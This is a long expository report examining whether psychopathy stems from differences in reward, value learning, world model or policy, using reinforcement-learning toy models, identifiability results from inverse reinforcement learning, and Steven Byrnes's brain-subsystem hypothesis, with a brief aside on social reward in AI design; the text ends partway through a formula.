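# Reward, learning, world model or action selection: locating the social deficit in psychopathy

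## Psychopathy and the four parts of a learning agent

Psychopathy is a set of personality traits that combines callousness, shallow emotion and manipulation with impulsive, antisocial behaviour. People who score high on these traits harm others with little restraint or remorse, and researchers disagree about why. Suppose a boy takes a toy from another child, who cries. Most children find the crying unpleasant and do this sort of thing less as they grow up, but a few keep doing it. The crying may not bother them, or it may bother them but hardly change what they expect from taking things. They may not foresee the crying, or may not connect it with what they did. Or they may know that the other child will cry and that they will dislike it, but grab the toy before this knowledge has any effect.

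Each explanation locates the difference in a separate part of a learning system. In reinforcement learning, the theory of how agents learn from reward and punishment, these parts are called the reward function, value, the world model and the policy. This report examines which of them differs in psychopathy. "Deficit" here means a difference from the typical case, not necessarily damage. For example, a boy who is indifferent to crying might have an undamaged brain.

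### Defining and measuring psychopathy

The modern concept of psychopathy goes back to the psychiatrist Hervey Cleckley in the 1940s. *Prevalence of Psychopathy in the General Adult Population* (Sanz-García, Gesteira and colleagues, 2021) recounts that Cleckley defined it by personality: no nervousness, no remorse, shallow feelings, and a charming and apparently normal surface. He did not consider crime essential. Robert Hare drew on this account for the Psychopathy Checklist-Revised (PCL-R), published in 1991 and now the standard instrument in prisons. A rater interviews the person, reads the files and scores 20 items as 0, 1 or 2, for a total between 0 and 40. The usual cut-off of 30 is a convention, and *Aggressive Antisocial Behaviors Are Related to Character Maturity*, a study of young Swedish violent offenders, mentions a proposal to use 25 in Europe.

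Most of the items fall into two factors, each with two facets. The table follows the list in *Rational, emotional, or both?*, a study of moral decisions that used the German version.

| Factor | Facet | Items |
|---|---|---|
| 1: core personality traits | Interpersonal | superficial charm, grandiosity, pathological lying, manipulation |
| 1: core personality traits | Affective | lack of remorse, shallow affect, lack of empathy, failure to accept responsibility |
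| 2: social deviance | Lifestyle | proneness to boredom, impulsivity, irresponsibility, parasitic lifestyle, no realistic long-term goals |
| 2: social deviance | Antisocial | poor behavioural control, early conduct problems, juvenile delinquency, revoked conditional release, criminal versatility |

A person can lose ten points anywhere on this checklist and still reach 30, so people who reach that score may not all have the same underlying difference. Part of the score also comes from a person's criminal record. Sanz-García and colleagues point out that Hare developed the PCL-R on prisoners and that it gives crime more weight than Cleckley did. A high score is therefore partly a measure of the behaviour that a mechanism is supposed to explain.

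The estimated prevalence of psychopathy also depends on the instrument. Sanz-García and colleagues pooled 16 samples with 11,497 adults from the general population and estimated a prevalence of 4.5%, but only 1.2% using the PCL-R. They interpret the research as favouring a dimension over a category, with people having these traits to different degrees and no natural break at a score of 30 or anywhere else.

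Psychopathy is not a diagnosis in the DSM-5, the American psychiatric manual, which instead has antisocial personality disorder for adults and conduct disorder mainly for children and adolescents. Both diagnoses are based largely on behaviour such as repeated aggression, theft or rule-breaking. Pauli and Lockwood (2022), in *The computational psychiatry of antisocial behaviour and psychopathy*, note that psychopathy is more closely tied to emotion, especially callousness and a lack of conscience. Psychopathy and antisocial personality disorder overlap less than everyday use of the words suggests. According to Chang, Tillem and colleagues (2021), in *Cognitive Empathy in Subtypes of Antisocial Individuals*, between 50% and 66% of male prisoners meet the criteria for antisocial personality disorder, while about 15% to 25% of prisoners meet those for psychopathy. In *A prospective, longitudinal,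 study of men with borderline personality disorder*, only 12% of 49 men with antisocial personality disorder alone scored 30 or more on the PCL-R. That is about six men, so the percentage is imprecise, but it is consistent with the prison estimates. Most participants in a study that recruits by antisocial personality disorder will therefore not have psychopathy.

In young people, researchers measure callous-unemotional traits (low empathy, little guilt and shallow emotion), which correspond to the affective side of adult psychopathy. The DSM-5 uses these traits to identify a subgroup of conduct disorder "with limited prosocial emotions". According to *Limited prosocial emotions (LPE) specifier in conduct disorder and offending behavior*, a young person qualifies by showing at least two of four features for twelve months, across several relationships and settings. The features are lack of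 remorse, callous lack of empathy, unconcern about performance, and shallow affect. Conduct disorder affects about 3.2% of young people worldwide. *The Interplay between Fear Reactivity and Callous–Unemotional Traits* reports that 12% to 46% of those affected have marked callous-unemotional traits. Many of the experiments on learning tested adolescents, in whom these traits raise the risk of adult psychopathy but are not the same thing.

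Some critics doubt that the diagnosis picks out a real condition. In a book covered by The Marshall Project (2025), Rasmus Rosenberg Larsen, a philosopher at the University of Toronto, argues that very little science supports it. Palo Alto University's *When Does a Man Become a Monster?* presents a review of 66 studies that tested the empathy of people rated with the PCL family of checklists. Of 1,672 reported effects in 5,711 people, about 89% were null. The studies differed too much for a meta-analysis, and a count of null results cannot rule out a modest difference. Still, the finding is a reason not to infer the mechanism from the checklist. "Lack of empathy" on the PCL-R is a rater's judgement of how someone has lived. That way of living may come from a weak response to other people's distress or from something else.

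### Reward function, value, world model and policy

Teaching slides from Rose-Hulman (2020), an American engineering college, list the standard elements of a reinforcement learning system: a reward function, a value function, a policy and an optional model of the environment. All four are involved when the boy takes the toy.

The reward function is the rule that turns what happens to an agent into a positive or negative signal. For the boy, holding the toy is positive and the other child's crying is typically negative. In animals this rule is largely innate. For example, a baby doesn't have to be taught that sugar is pleasant and a burn is unpleasant.

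Value is the agent's learned estimate of how much reward a situation or action will bring. Slides from Vanderbilt University (2019) describe reward as what is good immediately and value as what is good in the long run. Grabbing a toy feels good for a second, but grabbing has low value if the other child then cries, a parent takes the toy back and nobody wants to play. A boy learns this after going through it a few times.

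The world model is the agent's set of learned predictions about what will happen, including what other people perceive, believe and feel. A good world model lets the boy foresee that a child he has never met will cry. The slides call the world model optional because an agent without one can still learn, but only by trial and error.

The policy is the rule that turns values and predictions into actions. In *Reinforcement Learning*, Barto defines it as a function that gives the probability of each possible action in every state. A policy can include tendencies that depend little on value. Pauli and Lockwood mention models with a bias towards acting regardless of the expected outcome. A boy with a strong bias like this would reach for the toy even while expecting to regret it.

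The simplest equation for learning is a version of a rule that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972:

Q ← Q + α(r − Q)

Q is the boy's current estimate of the value of taking the toy. The reward he receives this time is r. The prediction error, r − Q, is how much better or worse things went than he expected. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, is the fraction of the error he uses to correct his estimate. The arrow means the new Q replaces the old one.

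A second equation turns the value into a choice:

P(act) = 1/(1 + exp(−βQ))

P(act) is the probability that he takes the toy, and exp is the exponential function. β (zero or larger) measures how strongly value affects his choice. When β is 0, he takes the toy half the time whatever he has learned, and when β is very large, he almost always chooses the option with the higher value. The formula assumes that leaving the toy alone has a value of 0. *Expecting the unexpected*, a review of learning under uncertainty across development, gives the general form, which replaces Q with the difference between the two options' values.

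In an invented example, the toy is worth +1 to the boy and the crying −2, so r = −1. At first he thinks only of the toy, so Q = 1. With α = 0.2 and β = 2, he takes the toy with a probability of 0.88. The first theft brings a prediction error of −2, and Q drops to 0.6. After four thefts Q is about −0.18 and the probability is 0.41; after ten the probability is 0.17. If the crying instead counts for nothing, the reward is 1, as he expected. The prediction error is then zero, so the probability stays at 0.88 however often he takes the toy, even though his learning rate is still 0.2.

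In these equations, r is the value of an event to this particular agent, not the event itself. Psychologists call this outcome sensitivity when they compare people. Experimenters cannot observe it, so they usually fix it by assumption. In *Ageing is associated with disrupted reinforcement learning whilst learning to help others*, participants learned which symbols earned points for themselves or for another person, and the model coded a reward as 1. If some participants valued the other person's points less, that difference had to appear in one of the other parameters. This is one reason behaviour alone does not reveal which part of the agent is different.

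Some evidence from the brain supports the equations. Pauli and Lockwood describe a 1997 finding by Wolfram Schultz and colleagues that dopamine neurons fire faster after an unexpected reward and slow down when an expected reward doesn't come, which is roughly how a prediction error should behave. But a good model of learning does not show which of the four parts psychopathy affects. A medical review, *Psychopathy* (2021), lists disruptions in emotional responsiveness, decisions based on reinforcement, and attention. These seem to involve at least three of the four parts.

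### The learning and steering subsystems

The equations take r as given, so they do not explain why crying should count as −2 for one boy and as nothing for another. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher, has a hypothesis about where such numbers come from. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* he divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum, starts out knowing almost nothing and learns throughout life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, has circuits that follow a genetic plan. It holds the innate drives that make pain bad and food good when one is hungry, and on Byrnes's account also the drives behind compassion, spite and the wish to be liked. The steering subsystem therefore supplies the reward function, and the learning subsystem contains the values and the world model.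 The policy is mostly learned too, although the steering subsystem also runs innate reflexes.

This division makes it hard to explain how an inborn circuit can react to the boy's thought "she is sad because I took it." The thought is a pattern of activity in a cortex that learned all its concepts from scratch, so the genome cannot specify which pattern that will be. Byrnes uses the fear of spiders to explain how the circuit can still react. A crude detector in the brainstem responds to skittering movement and sets off alarm. Meanwhile, predictors in the striatum and amygdala learn which thoughts tend to go with the alarm. The thought of a spider can then set off the alarm with no spider in sight.

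To explain social feelings, Byrnes proposes inborn detectors for faces and voices, and a brief, involuntary echo of what the other person seems to feel. The steering subsystem can convert this echo into reward or punishment. *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* uses the same mechanism to explain schadenfreude, where another person's pain brings pleasure. In his scheme, the reward function also depends on learned parts. If the boy's brain never produces the echo, an inborn aversion to other people's pain has nothing to act on.

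All this is a hypothesis. Byrnes calls the two-part division "rock-solid in my mind" but his specific social circuits "much more new and speculative". A sympathetic essay in the magazine Asterisk calls the theory "far from validated in its details". It cites a 2023 study by Fei Chen and colleagues, who found that a disproportionate number of the mouse brain's cell types are in the hypothalamus, midbrain and brainstem. This is consistent with these regions containing many specialized inborn rules, but those rules could just as well govern hormones or body temperature as responses to other mice. Catherine Dulac's laboratory found more relevant evidence, a circuit in the mouse hypothalamus that makes isolation unpleasant and drives the animal to seek company.

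Byrnes also uses psychopathy as evidence that the wish to be liked is an innate drive, like hunger, rather than a learned strategy. He argues that the wish varies greatly between people and seems to be almost absent in some psychopaths, as one would expect if it were innate. The argument is suggestive at best, since people also differ greatly in things they plainly learn, such as religious belief.

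Brain scans will not easily show which part of the agent is impaired. *Psychopathy* names the prefrontal and insular cortices, the amygdala and the striatum as the main sites of abnormality, and on Byrnes's map all of these belong to the learning subsystem. These findings seem to count against a reward account, though regions that learn from an unusual reward signal would also look unusual. Byrnes complains that social neuroscientists neglect the hypothalamus and brainstem. Pauli and Lockwood add that a meta-analysis of 134 imaging studies of psychopathy found low reliability.

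The location of the deficit matters for artificial intelligence because a designer does not control all four parts in the same way. The designer of a reinforcement learning agent writes its reward function, or at least the procedure that produces it. The agent then learns its values, and its world model if it has one, from experience. One part of the reward function, the social-reward specification, covers other people's feelings, welfare or approval. If psychopathy came from an unusual innate reward, it would be a natural example of what happens when a capable learner has the wrong social reward. It is less clear whether a deficit elsewhere would teach a designer anything. Byrnes took up the subject because he thinks someone may one day build artificial general intelligence on the same principles as the brain, and he wants it to care about people for their own sake. Asterisk notes that developers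 do not train today's large language models on those principles, and that if such models turn out to be enough for general intelligence, Byrnes's picture of the brain has much less to offer on AI safety.

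## How different faults produce the same behaviour, and how to tell them apart

Many combinations of reward, value, world model and policy would lead a boy to steal toys equally often. The right explanation is therefore not identifiable from a count of his thefts, meaning that the count cannot single it out from the others that fit. An experimenter who can change the situation can rule out more explanations, but has to assume some things about the boy that his behaviour cannot confirm.

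### Four faults that look alike

Take a typical boy with the same numbers as before: +1 for the toy, −2 for the owner's distress and β = 2. Once he has taken toys often enough to know what follows, Q is −1 and he takes the toy 12% of the time. Each of the following changes, invented to keep the arithmetic easy, raises the figure to 73%:

- The owner's distress costs him only 0.5, which is a fault in the reward function. Q is 1 − 0.5 = 0.5, so βQ is 1.
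- Distress costs him the full 2, but he learns about it at a rate of only 0.028 and has had ten experiences. This is a fault in learning values. He has learned a fraction 1 − 0.972^10 of the cost, about a quarter, so he expects to lose 0.49 and βQ is again about 1.
- Distress costs him the full 2 when he notices it, but he notices it only a quarter of the time. This is a fault in the world model. On average he expects to lose 0.5, and βQ is 1.
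- He feels and knows everything that the typical boy does, but he has a bias of +3 towards acting. This is a fault in the policy. The bias adds to βQ, and −2 + 3 = 1.

The boy's choice depends only on this total, so the four boys behave alike. The world-model figure assumes that the boy averages over occasions. If he instead noticed the distress fully on one occasion and not at all on the next three, he would take the toy 12% of the time when he noticed and 88% when he didn't, or 69% overall.

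A low β, which makes choices erratic, is not on the list because it cannot by itself explain why a boy takes toys most of the time. If his choices hardly depend on value, he takes toys close to 50% of the time, and he cannot go above 50% while Q is negative.

### Tests that separate the four faults

The experimenter can tell the boys apart by changing the situation. After a hundred experiences, the slow learner's rate falls to about 15%, because he has learned 94% of the negative value of the owner's distress. The other three have nothing left to learn and stay at 73%. Giving accurate information about the owner before each choice returns the boy with the faulty world model to 12%. This does not change the slow learner's rate, because he already foresees the distress but has not yet learned how much he dislikes it. The experimenter can identify the biased boy by offering a neutral action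 (Q = 0), which he performs 95% of the time and the others perform 50% of the time.

| Boy | Usual situation | After 100 experiences | With accurate information | Neutral action | No material gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 12% | 12% | 12% | 50% | 2% |
| Distress costs too little | 73% | 73% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Learns too slowly | 73% | 15% | 73% | 50% | 27% |
| Often misses distress | 73% | 73% | 12% | 50% | 27% |
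| Biased towards acting | 73% | 73% | 73% | 95% | 27% |

The last column shows the effect of removing the material gain, for example by using a broken toy that nobody wants. This lowers βQ by 2 for every boy, so all four faulty boys go from 73% to 27%. The test distinguishes them from the typical boy but not from each other, even though it seems a good way to find out whether a boy cares about the owner. An experiment can therefore show a large group difference without locating the fault behind it. Doubling the owner's distress would be more useful, since the biased boy would drop to 5% and the other three only to about 50%.

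The three tests that work do not rule out the reward fault. This is only weak evidence for it, because a fault that nobody has thought of could also pass those tests.

Each test also relies on changing only one thing, which is harder with real children than in a mathematical model. If an adult tells the boy that the owner will be upset, he may infer that the adult disapproves or is watching. That gives him a new reason not to take the toy, and could make any of the four boys take it less often. The experimenter needs a way to convey the owner's feelings without giving that impression.

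A boy would need a learning rate of about 0.0003, which is barely learning, to remain at 73% after a thousand experiences. A merely low learning rate is therefore a poor explanation for an adult who has hurt people all his life, unless he has to learn from scratch with each new victim.

Testing with a neutral action can miss a bias that appears only when there is something to gain. In the toy example, a boy whose bias arises only when he sees something he wants would perform a neutral action 50% of the time, and the experimenter would wrongly conclude that his reward function was at fault. Richter, de Boer and colleagues (2021), in *Motivational learning biases are differentially modulated by genetic determinants*, used a task that can detect this kind of bias. Participants saw one of four abstract pictures and had to learn by trial and error whether to press a button or hold still. With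 two of the pictures the correct response usually won 50 cents, and with the other two it usually avoided a loss of 50 cents. This gives four conditions: act to win, act to avoid losing, hold still to win, and hold still to avoid losing. A constant bias towards acting makes people press too often in all four, whereas a tendency to act when a reward is in prospect causes the most errors when holding still wins money. Their model gave each tendency its own parameter.

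### Parameters that trade off

The reward fault in the example concerned distress alone. A boy might instead feel everything less, the toy included. Let ρ (the Greek letter rho) stand for his overall outcome sensitivity, a number that multiplies every reward and punishment he receives. If he starts with no expectations, the learning rule makes all his values ρ times as large on every trial, and the choice rule becomes

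P(act) = 1/(1 + exp(−βρQ))

where Q is the value that a boy with ρ = 1 would have learned. Only the product βρ affects behaviour. A boy with β = 2 and ρ = 0.25 takes the toy 38% of the time, and so does a boy with β = 0.5 and ρ = 1. More trials would not help, because the two descriptions agree about every choice. As far as choices go, "he doesn't care much about what happens" and "he cares as much as anyone but chooses erratically" are the same hypothesis.

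Modellers deal with this by fixing either reward sensitivity or β, which measures how consistently people choose. Some code every reward as 1 and estimate β. Others, including Richter and colleagues, leave out β and estimate sensitivity. A published difference in "reward sensitivity" may therefore be a difference in choice consistency.

The exact trade-off applies only to overall sensitivity. If a boy enjoys the toy as much as anyone but minds the distress less, the changed ratio between the two can turn a negative Q positive, which changing β cannot do while β stays at zero or above. The explanation of psychopathy examined here is a specific indifference to other people's distress, so it can be distinguished from a change in β, but only if the experimenter varies gains and distress separately.

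Sensitivity also trades off with the learning rate, though not exactly. If distress really costs a boy c and his learning rate is α, then after n experiences he expects it to cost

c(1 − (1 − α)^n)

For the first few experiences this is close to n × α × c, so early behaviour depends almost entirely on the product of α and c. For example, one boy might be sensitive to distress but learn slowly (c = 2, α = 0.05), while another is less sensitive but learns faster (c = 0.5, α = 0.2). The product is 0.1 for both. With β = 2, they take the toy 81% and 82% of the time after three experiences. After fifty, the first boy is down to 16%, while the second has levelled off at 73%. They diverge because sensitivity determines the final level, and the learning rate determines only how quickly a boy reaches it.

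In a short experiment, indifference can therefore look like slow learning, which matters for any study of learning from punishment in psychopathy. The experimenter must also make sure that both boys have all fifty experiences, because a boy who stops taking toys no longer learns about them.

### Parameter recovery and the case of anhedonia

Researchers can use a parameter recovery test to check in advance whether a task separates the parameters. They choose parameter values, simulate participants with those values, fit the model to the simulated choices, and see whether they get the original values back.

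For example, *Punishments Enhance Reward Learning by Modulating Striatal Prediction Errors* (Carvalheiro, Queirazza and colleagues, 2026) tested whether its model's parameters could be recovered from simulated choices. In the first experiment, 102 people learned which symbols won or lost points, and the researchers estimated learning rates and β for each person. They then simulated 102 virtual participants with those estimates, repeated this 500 times, and correlated the recovered values with the originals. A model with an added parameter for reward sensitivity fitted no better and had "very poor identifiability", meaning that its estimates were hard to separate from those of the other parameters. This is expected because sensitivity and β enter the choice rule almost as a product.

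Carvalheiro and colleagues dropped the extra parameter. Their main result, that people learned faster from rewards when punishments occurred in the same block of trials, rests partly on the assumption that a point was worth the same in both kinds of block. They were careful about β, repeating the analysis with β fixed at 10 and also analysing the product of learning rate and β, which data determine better than either number alone. However, even a perfect recovery test shows only that the method finds the right parameters when people learn in the way the model describes, and real participants may learn differently.

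Researchers studying anhedonia, the reduced ability to feel pleasure that is common in depression, have already had to distinguish reward sensitivity from learning rate. Depressed people often respond less to rewards in experiments. This may be because the rewards mean less to them, or because they learn less from rewards that they enjoy as much as anyone. Huys, Pizzagalli and colleagues (2013) tried to separate these explanations in *Mapping anhedonia onto reinforcement learning* by pooling six datasets with 392 sessions from 313 people.

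All six used versions of the same task. A cartoon face appeared with a long or short mouth, visible for a tenth of a second, and participants reported which they saw. The mouths were usually 13 and 11.5 millimetres long, but one dataset used a smaller difference, which made the task harder. A correct answer earned a reward 75% of the time for one length and 30% for the other. Over three blocks of 100 trials, people drift towards the answer rewarded more often when they are unsure. Simulations showed that lower reward sensitivity or a lower learning rate would weaken this drift in roughly the same way. The two faults differ in the final level the drift reaches, and Huys and colleagues fitted their models to every choice to find that difference.

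People with higher anhedonia scores had lower reward sensitivity, but their learning rates did not differ reliably. The estimates of the two parameters were correlated at −0.41, partly because a change in one can make up for a change in the other. To check whether this correlation had produced the result, the researchers simulated 70 datasets of the same size and repeated the analysis on each. The median p-value was 0.04 for the link between anhedonia and reward sensitivity, and 0.71 for the link between anhedonia and learning rate. The first figure is only just below the conventional threshold of 0.05, even though the study was many times larger than most experiments on psychopathy.

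The evidence from comparing diagnosed groups was weaker. A model in which depressed and healthy people differed in sensitivity clearly outperformed one in which they differed in learning rate, but neither had strong support over a model with no group difference. Sensitivity is therefore the better candidate if the groups differ, though the data leave some doubt that they do. Huys and colleagues also acknowledge that changing β would have exactly the same effect as changing sensitivity in their task, so they may have measured how consistently people chose instead.

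Later work has not settled the matter. In *Reinforcement Learning Disruptions in Individuals With Depression and Sensitivity to Symptom Change*, depressed people with more anhedonia had a lower learning rate and higher outcome sensitivity, the opposite of the earlier pattern. The association disappeared when the analysis included people without depression. A trade-off between the two parameter estimates could also produce these opposite shifts, although the study's model-free results did suggest some link between anhedonia and reward learning. *Anhedonic Traits Do Not Impair Performance in a 3-Arm Bandit Task* reports no impairment in repeated choices between three uncertain options. Anhedonia is easier to study than psychopathy in one respect, because money is simple to deliver hundreds of times and another person's distress is not.

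### What behaviour cannot reveal about reward

Computer scientists have studied the general form of this problem as inverse reinforcement learning, which looks for the reward function behind observed behaviour, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning finds good behaviour for a given reward function. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, suggested using it to find out what a natural system is optimizing, which is close to what a researcher wants to know about the boy.

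Ng and Russell found that many reward functions always fit the observed behaviour. Even a reward of zero for everything fits, because every possible behaviour is then equally good. As a heuristic, they proposed choosing the reward function under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin. Treating behaviour as optimal can be sensible for a skilled driver, but for the boy it means treating each theft as something he wanted, which rules out a bias in his policy from the start.

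Some of this ambiguity has an exact form. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, showed that one can add certain rewards to an agent's reward function without changing the best course of action. Assign any number Φ to each state of the world, and whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, add

γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the factor by which the agent discounts rewards one step later. Suppose Φ is 3 while the boy holds someone else's toy and 0 otherwise. He then gets a thrill of nearly 3 when he grabs the toy and a letdown of 3 when he gives it back. Counted from the start, the thrill, the letdown and a small cost while he holds the toy cancel exactly. His best plan is the same as for a boy who feels none of this. They also showed that no other kind of addition is safe in every environment.

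The two boys may be impossible to tell apart even while they are still learning the best plan. Wiewiora proved in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* that, for several standard learning methods, a learner who receives these extra rewards makes the same updates at every step as one who doesn't receive them but starts with different values. For a broad class of policies, the two learners' behaviour is indistinguishable throughout. The boy's behaviour could therefore be the same from beginning to end whether he has an innate thrill at taking things, which belongs to the reward function, or an initial expectation that taking things is good, which belongs to value.

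Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out how much ambiguity about the reward remains with unlimited data of different kinds. If an agent follows the choice rule used here with a known β, its behaviour in a single environment cannot show whether its reward includes the additions that Ng, Harada and Russell described. It also cannot show how the reward for an action is divided among the action's possible outcomes, because only the average affects the choice.

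For example, suppose owners cry after half of all thefts. One boy loses 2 when the owner cries and nothing otherwise. Another loses 1 after every theft, whether or not anyone cries, perhaps because he dislikes breaking rules. Both lose 1 per theft on average, so Q is 0 and both take the toy half the time. Only the first boy minds other children's distress, but their choices in this playgroup don't show which boy that is. If they move to a playgroup where owners always cry, the first boy takes the toy only 12% of the time, while the other still takes it 50% of the time.

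The example also shows why it is risky to apply an estimate from one setting to another. Skalse and colleagues prove that a reward function that fits one environment perfectly may be wrong by any amount in a new environment where actions lead to different outcomes. A reward function estimated from a computer game played in prison may therefore predict little about how the same person treats his family.

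All these results assume that the observer knows how the agent turns rewards into actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, dropped that assumption. They describe a person by a reward function and a "planner", which covers everything that leads from reward to behaviour, including biases and mistakes. The observer has to infer both from behaviour. Their first theorem is that any reward function fits any behaviour, given a suitable planner. The proof uses a planner that ignores the reward and always produces the observed behaviour.

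Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the usual approach of preferring simpler explanations fails to rule out absurd ones of this kind. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the planner and the reward together. By this measure, three absurd descriptions are about as short as any can be. In one, the person wants nothing and acts on a fixed script. In another, he wants to do exactly what he does at each moment. In the third, he always does what he wants least.

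A reasonable description can also be reversed with almost no added length. Suppose the typical boy dislikes the toy (−1) and enjoys the owner's distress (+2), so that Q = +1, but his β is −2, so he tends to choose what he likes less. He takes the toy 12% of the time, exactly like the boy who likes the toy and minds the distress. His choices fit both descriptions equally well. The report's choice rule excluded the reversed description in advance by requiring β to be zero or larger.

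The absurd descriptions are short only in a reasonable programming language, and there is no agreed definition of one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the sensible description is much longer, and support this with examples of how complicated and variable human biases are. But even if that conjecture is wrong, behaviour alone cannot determine both planner and reward. They point out that people still often agree about what others want and where they go wrong. They conclude that people must share "normative assumptions" that they did not get from observation, such as ideas about which wants are likely and what counts as a mistake.

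These assumptions work well enough in everyday life, but psychopathy is harder because those assumptions are part of what is in dispute. An observer who assumes that everyone minds a child's crying will explain the boy's thefts as bad learning, ignorance or impulse, while one who assumes that people do what they want will put them down to indifference.

### Assumptions and measurements that restore an answer

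The tests in the toy example worked because all the boys followed the same choice rule with β = 2, each had at most one fault, and each test changed only what it was meant to change. Researchers can get useful answers about real people if they can defend similar assumptions. They can safely assume that people usually prefer more money to less, but not that each person has only one fault.

Observing the same person in different situations removes some of the ambiguity, as the two playgroups show. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) proved more generally that if an agent's choices are partly random in a known way, its reward function can be identified by observing it pursue the same rewards in sufficiently different environments, or with two different discount factors. Changing the environment is more practical, since a person's discount factor is difficult to change. Skalse and colleagues also expect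 varying the environment to help more than collecting several kinds of data in one environment, because most kinds leave similar questions unanswered. None of this solves the problem that Armstrong and Mindermann raise, because an unknown planner can still distort behaviour in every new environment.

Direct comparisons between experiences reveal more about reward than ordinary behaviour does. Skalse and colleagues show that if a person compares short stretches of experience, down to single events, and errs more often when the two are close in value, the comparisons determine the reward for everything that could happen. If the person picks the better option 73% of the time, that rate shows how far apart the two options are in value, whereas error-free choices would show only which one the person prefers. The result requires unlimited data and errors that follow the assumed formula exactly,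 but the same idea suggests a more direct test for a reward fault than ruling out the other faults.

Once a person has heard a recording of someone in distress and knows what it is, an experimenter could repeatedly ask him to choose between hearing it again and losing a small sum of money. If both choices require pressing a button, a bias towards acting favours neither. Slow learning and a poor model of other people should matter little, because he has already heard the recording. The sum at which he chooses each option half the time doesn't depend on β, which sets how consistently he chooses the option he values more. That sum measures how much he dislikes hearing distress relative to losing money, so someone who cared equally little about both would still look normal.

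That last problem requires a measure of outcome sensitivity that doesn't rely on choices. Anhedonia researchers have tried using sugar. In *Objective measures of reward sensitivity and motivation*, people with high anhedonia were less sensitive to sucrose than people with low anhedonia. Earlier studies conflicted, possibly because some asked participants to rate the intensity of the sweetness and others looked for the weakest solution they could detect. Neither quite measures how much someone enjoys the taste. A measure of the body's reaction to another person's distress would raise a similar question, since a racing heart could come from sympathy, alarm or excitement. Such measures are still valuable because they don't pass through the policy as choices do, but they require an assumption about what a bodily response means instead of one about how people choose.

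A better account of how people make mistakes would also help. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes two approaches, building known facts about human behaviour into the model by hand and learning the model of behaviour from data. It reports that an earlier attempt to learn this model and the reward function in separate steps ran into significant practical difficulties. Building in known facts is a particular problem for psychopathy because most of those facts come from people without it.

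### Groups that contain different faults

Most studies of psychopathy compare group averages, which can mislead if people with the same checklist score have different faults. A group with equal numbers of boys with each of the four faults would take the toy 73% of the time in the usual situation, with no sign that the group is mixed. After a hundred experiences the average would fall to 58%. Accurate information would also bring it to 58%, and the group would take the neutral action 61% of the time instead of 50%. The average boy would seem to learn a little slowly, overlook a little too much and be a little too ready to act. But each boy has one severe fault, so a treatment designed for the average would suit none of them.

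Opposite differences within a group can also cancel out. If half the group learns unusually fast and half unusually slowly, the average learning rate looks normal and the group comparison gives a null result, even though every member's learning rate is unusual.

Pauli and Lockwood think it unlikely that all the antisocial diagnoses correspond to distinct underlying problems. Several might share a bias towards acting, and people with the same diagnosis might differ in what drives their behaviour. They describe two ways to investigate this. One is to train a computer program to sort people into groups. In one study, a program distinguished adults with antisocial personality disorder and psychopathy from healthy controls with 80% accuracy, using only grey matter scans. But such a program can use any difference between the groups, including age or ethnicity, and it doesn't explain why they differ.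 The other is to fit models like those above and compare the parameters.

Fitting a model doesn't by itself solve the problem of mixed groups. Researchers often have too few choices from each person for a precise estimate, so they also draw on data from the whole sample, which pulls uncertain individual values towards the average. Richter and colleagues treated all 281 of their participants as one population and compared people with different gene variants only afterwards. This avoids building the expected difference into the estimates, but if a tenth of a sample had a distinct fault, the same procedure would make those people look more like everyone else. Huys and colleagues instead gave each group its own average when they compared groups, which requires knowing beforehand who belongs to which group. Nobody knows this for the possible subtypes of psychopathy.

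The alternative is to give every participant all the tests, with enough trials to judge each person separately. This is feasible when faults are as large as in the toy example, where in twenty neutral trials the biased boy would act about nineteen times and the others about ten. Real differences are probably smaller and would take more trials to detect, and participants get bored. But the pattern across tests is informative even when individual scores are imprecise. If some people do badly on only one test and others do badly only on a different one, the group is mixed. If nearly everyone does slightly worse than normal on all of them, the group average may describe real individuals.

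## Altered reward from other people's distress, welfare and approval

In the toy example, the boy with the faulty reward function loses only 0.5 when the owner cries, while a typical boy loses 2. The example doesn't explain why he minds so little, but two hypotheses could. The psychologist James Blair proposed in the 1990s that people with psychopathy have a weak innate reaction to signs of distress. Byrnes suspects that the cause is weak bodily arousal, which would dull most feelings about other people, including the wish for their approval. Both hypotheses place the fault in the reward function, but they make different predictions about laughter, praise and power.

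### Blair's violence inhibition account

Blair started from animal behaviour. A dog that is losing a fight may roll over and bare its throat, and the stronger dog usually stops attacking. Blair proposed that humans have a similar inborn mechanism, which reacts to sad faces and crying.

Suppose the boy grabs the toy and the owner cries. The crying interrupts what the boy is doing, raises his arousal and feels unpleasant. After a few such episodes, the thought of grabbing brings back some of the unpleasantness, so he holds back before anyone cries. In the learning rule, the unpleasantness is part of r and the later reluctance is a lower Q for grabbing. If the mechanism hardly reacts to crying, r is close to the value of the toy alone, so the boy learns little reluctance even if his learning rate is normal.

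A typical boy who hits another child stops and feels bad when the child cries. Stopping is a reflex, which belongs to the policy, and feeling bad belongs to the reward function. A boy who lacked only the reflex would keep hitting a crying child, but he would feel bad and do it less in future. Blair's account can therefore explain a lifetime of harm without remorse only if the bad feeling is missing too.

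The mechanism reacts specifically to distress, so the account predicts normal reactions to a snarling dog or a cash prize. It makes no direct prediction about how much someone enjoys praise or a friend's good news.

### Byrnes's arousal hypothesis

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, Byrnes proposes that when a person briefly and involuntarily echoes what someone else seems to feel, two other signals determine the echo's reward value. One marks the other person as a friend or an enemy. The other is phasic arousal, a jump in alertness that lasts a fraction of a second when a person notices somebody. Byrnes thinks this arousal tracks how much seems to be at stake. For example, someone may feel equally friendly towards a neighbour and a boss, but react more strongly to the boss's displeasure.

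Byrnes explains this in words and diagrams. A rough formula for it would be

r_social = A × F × V

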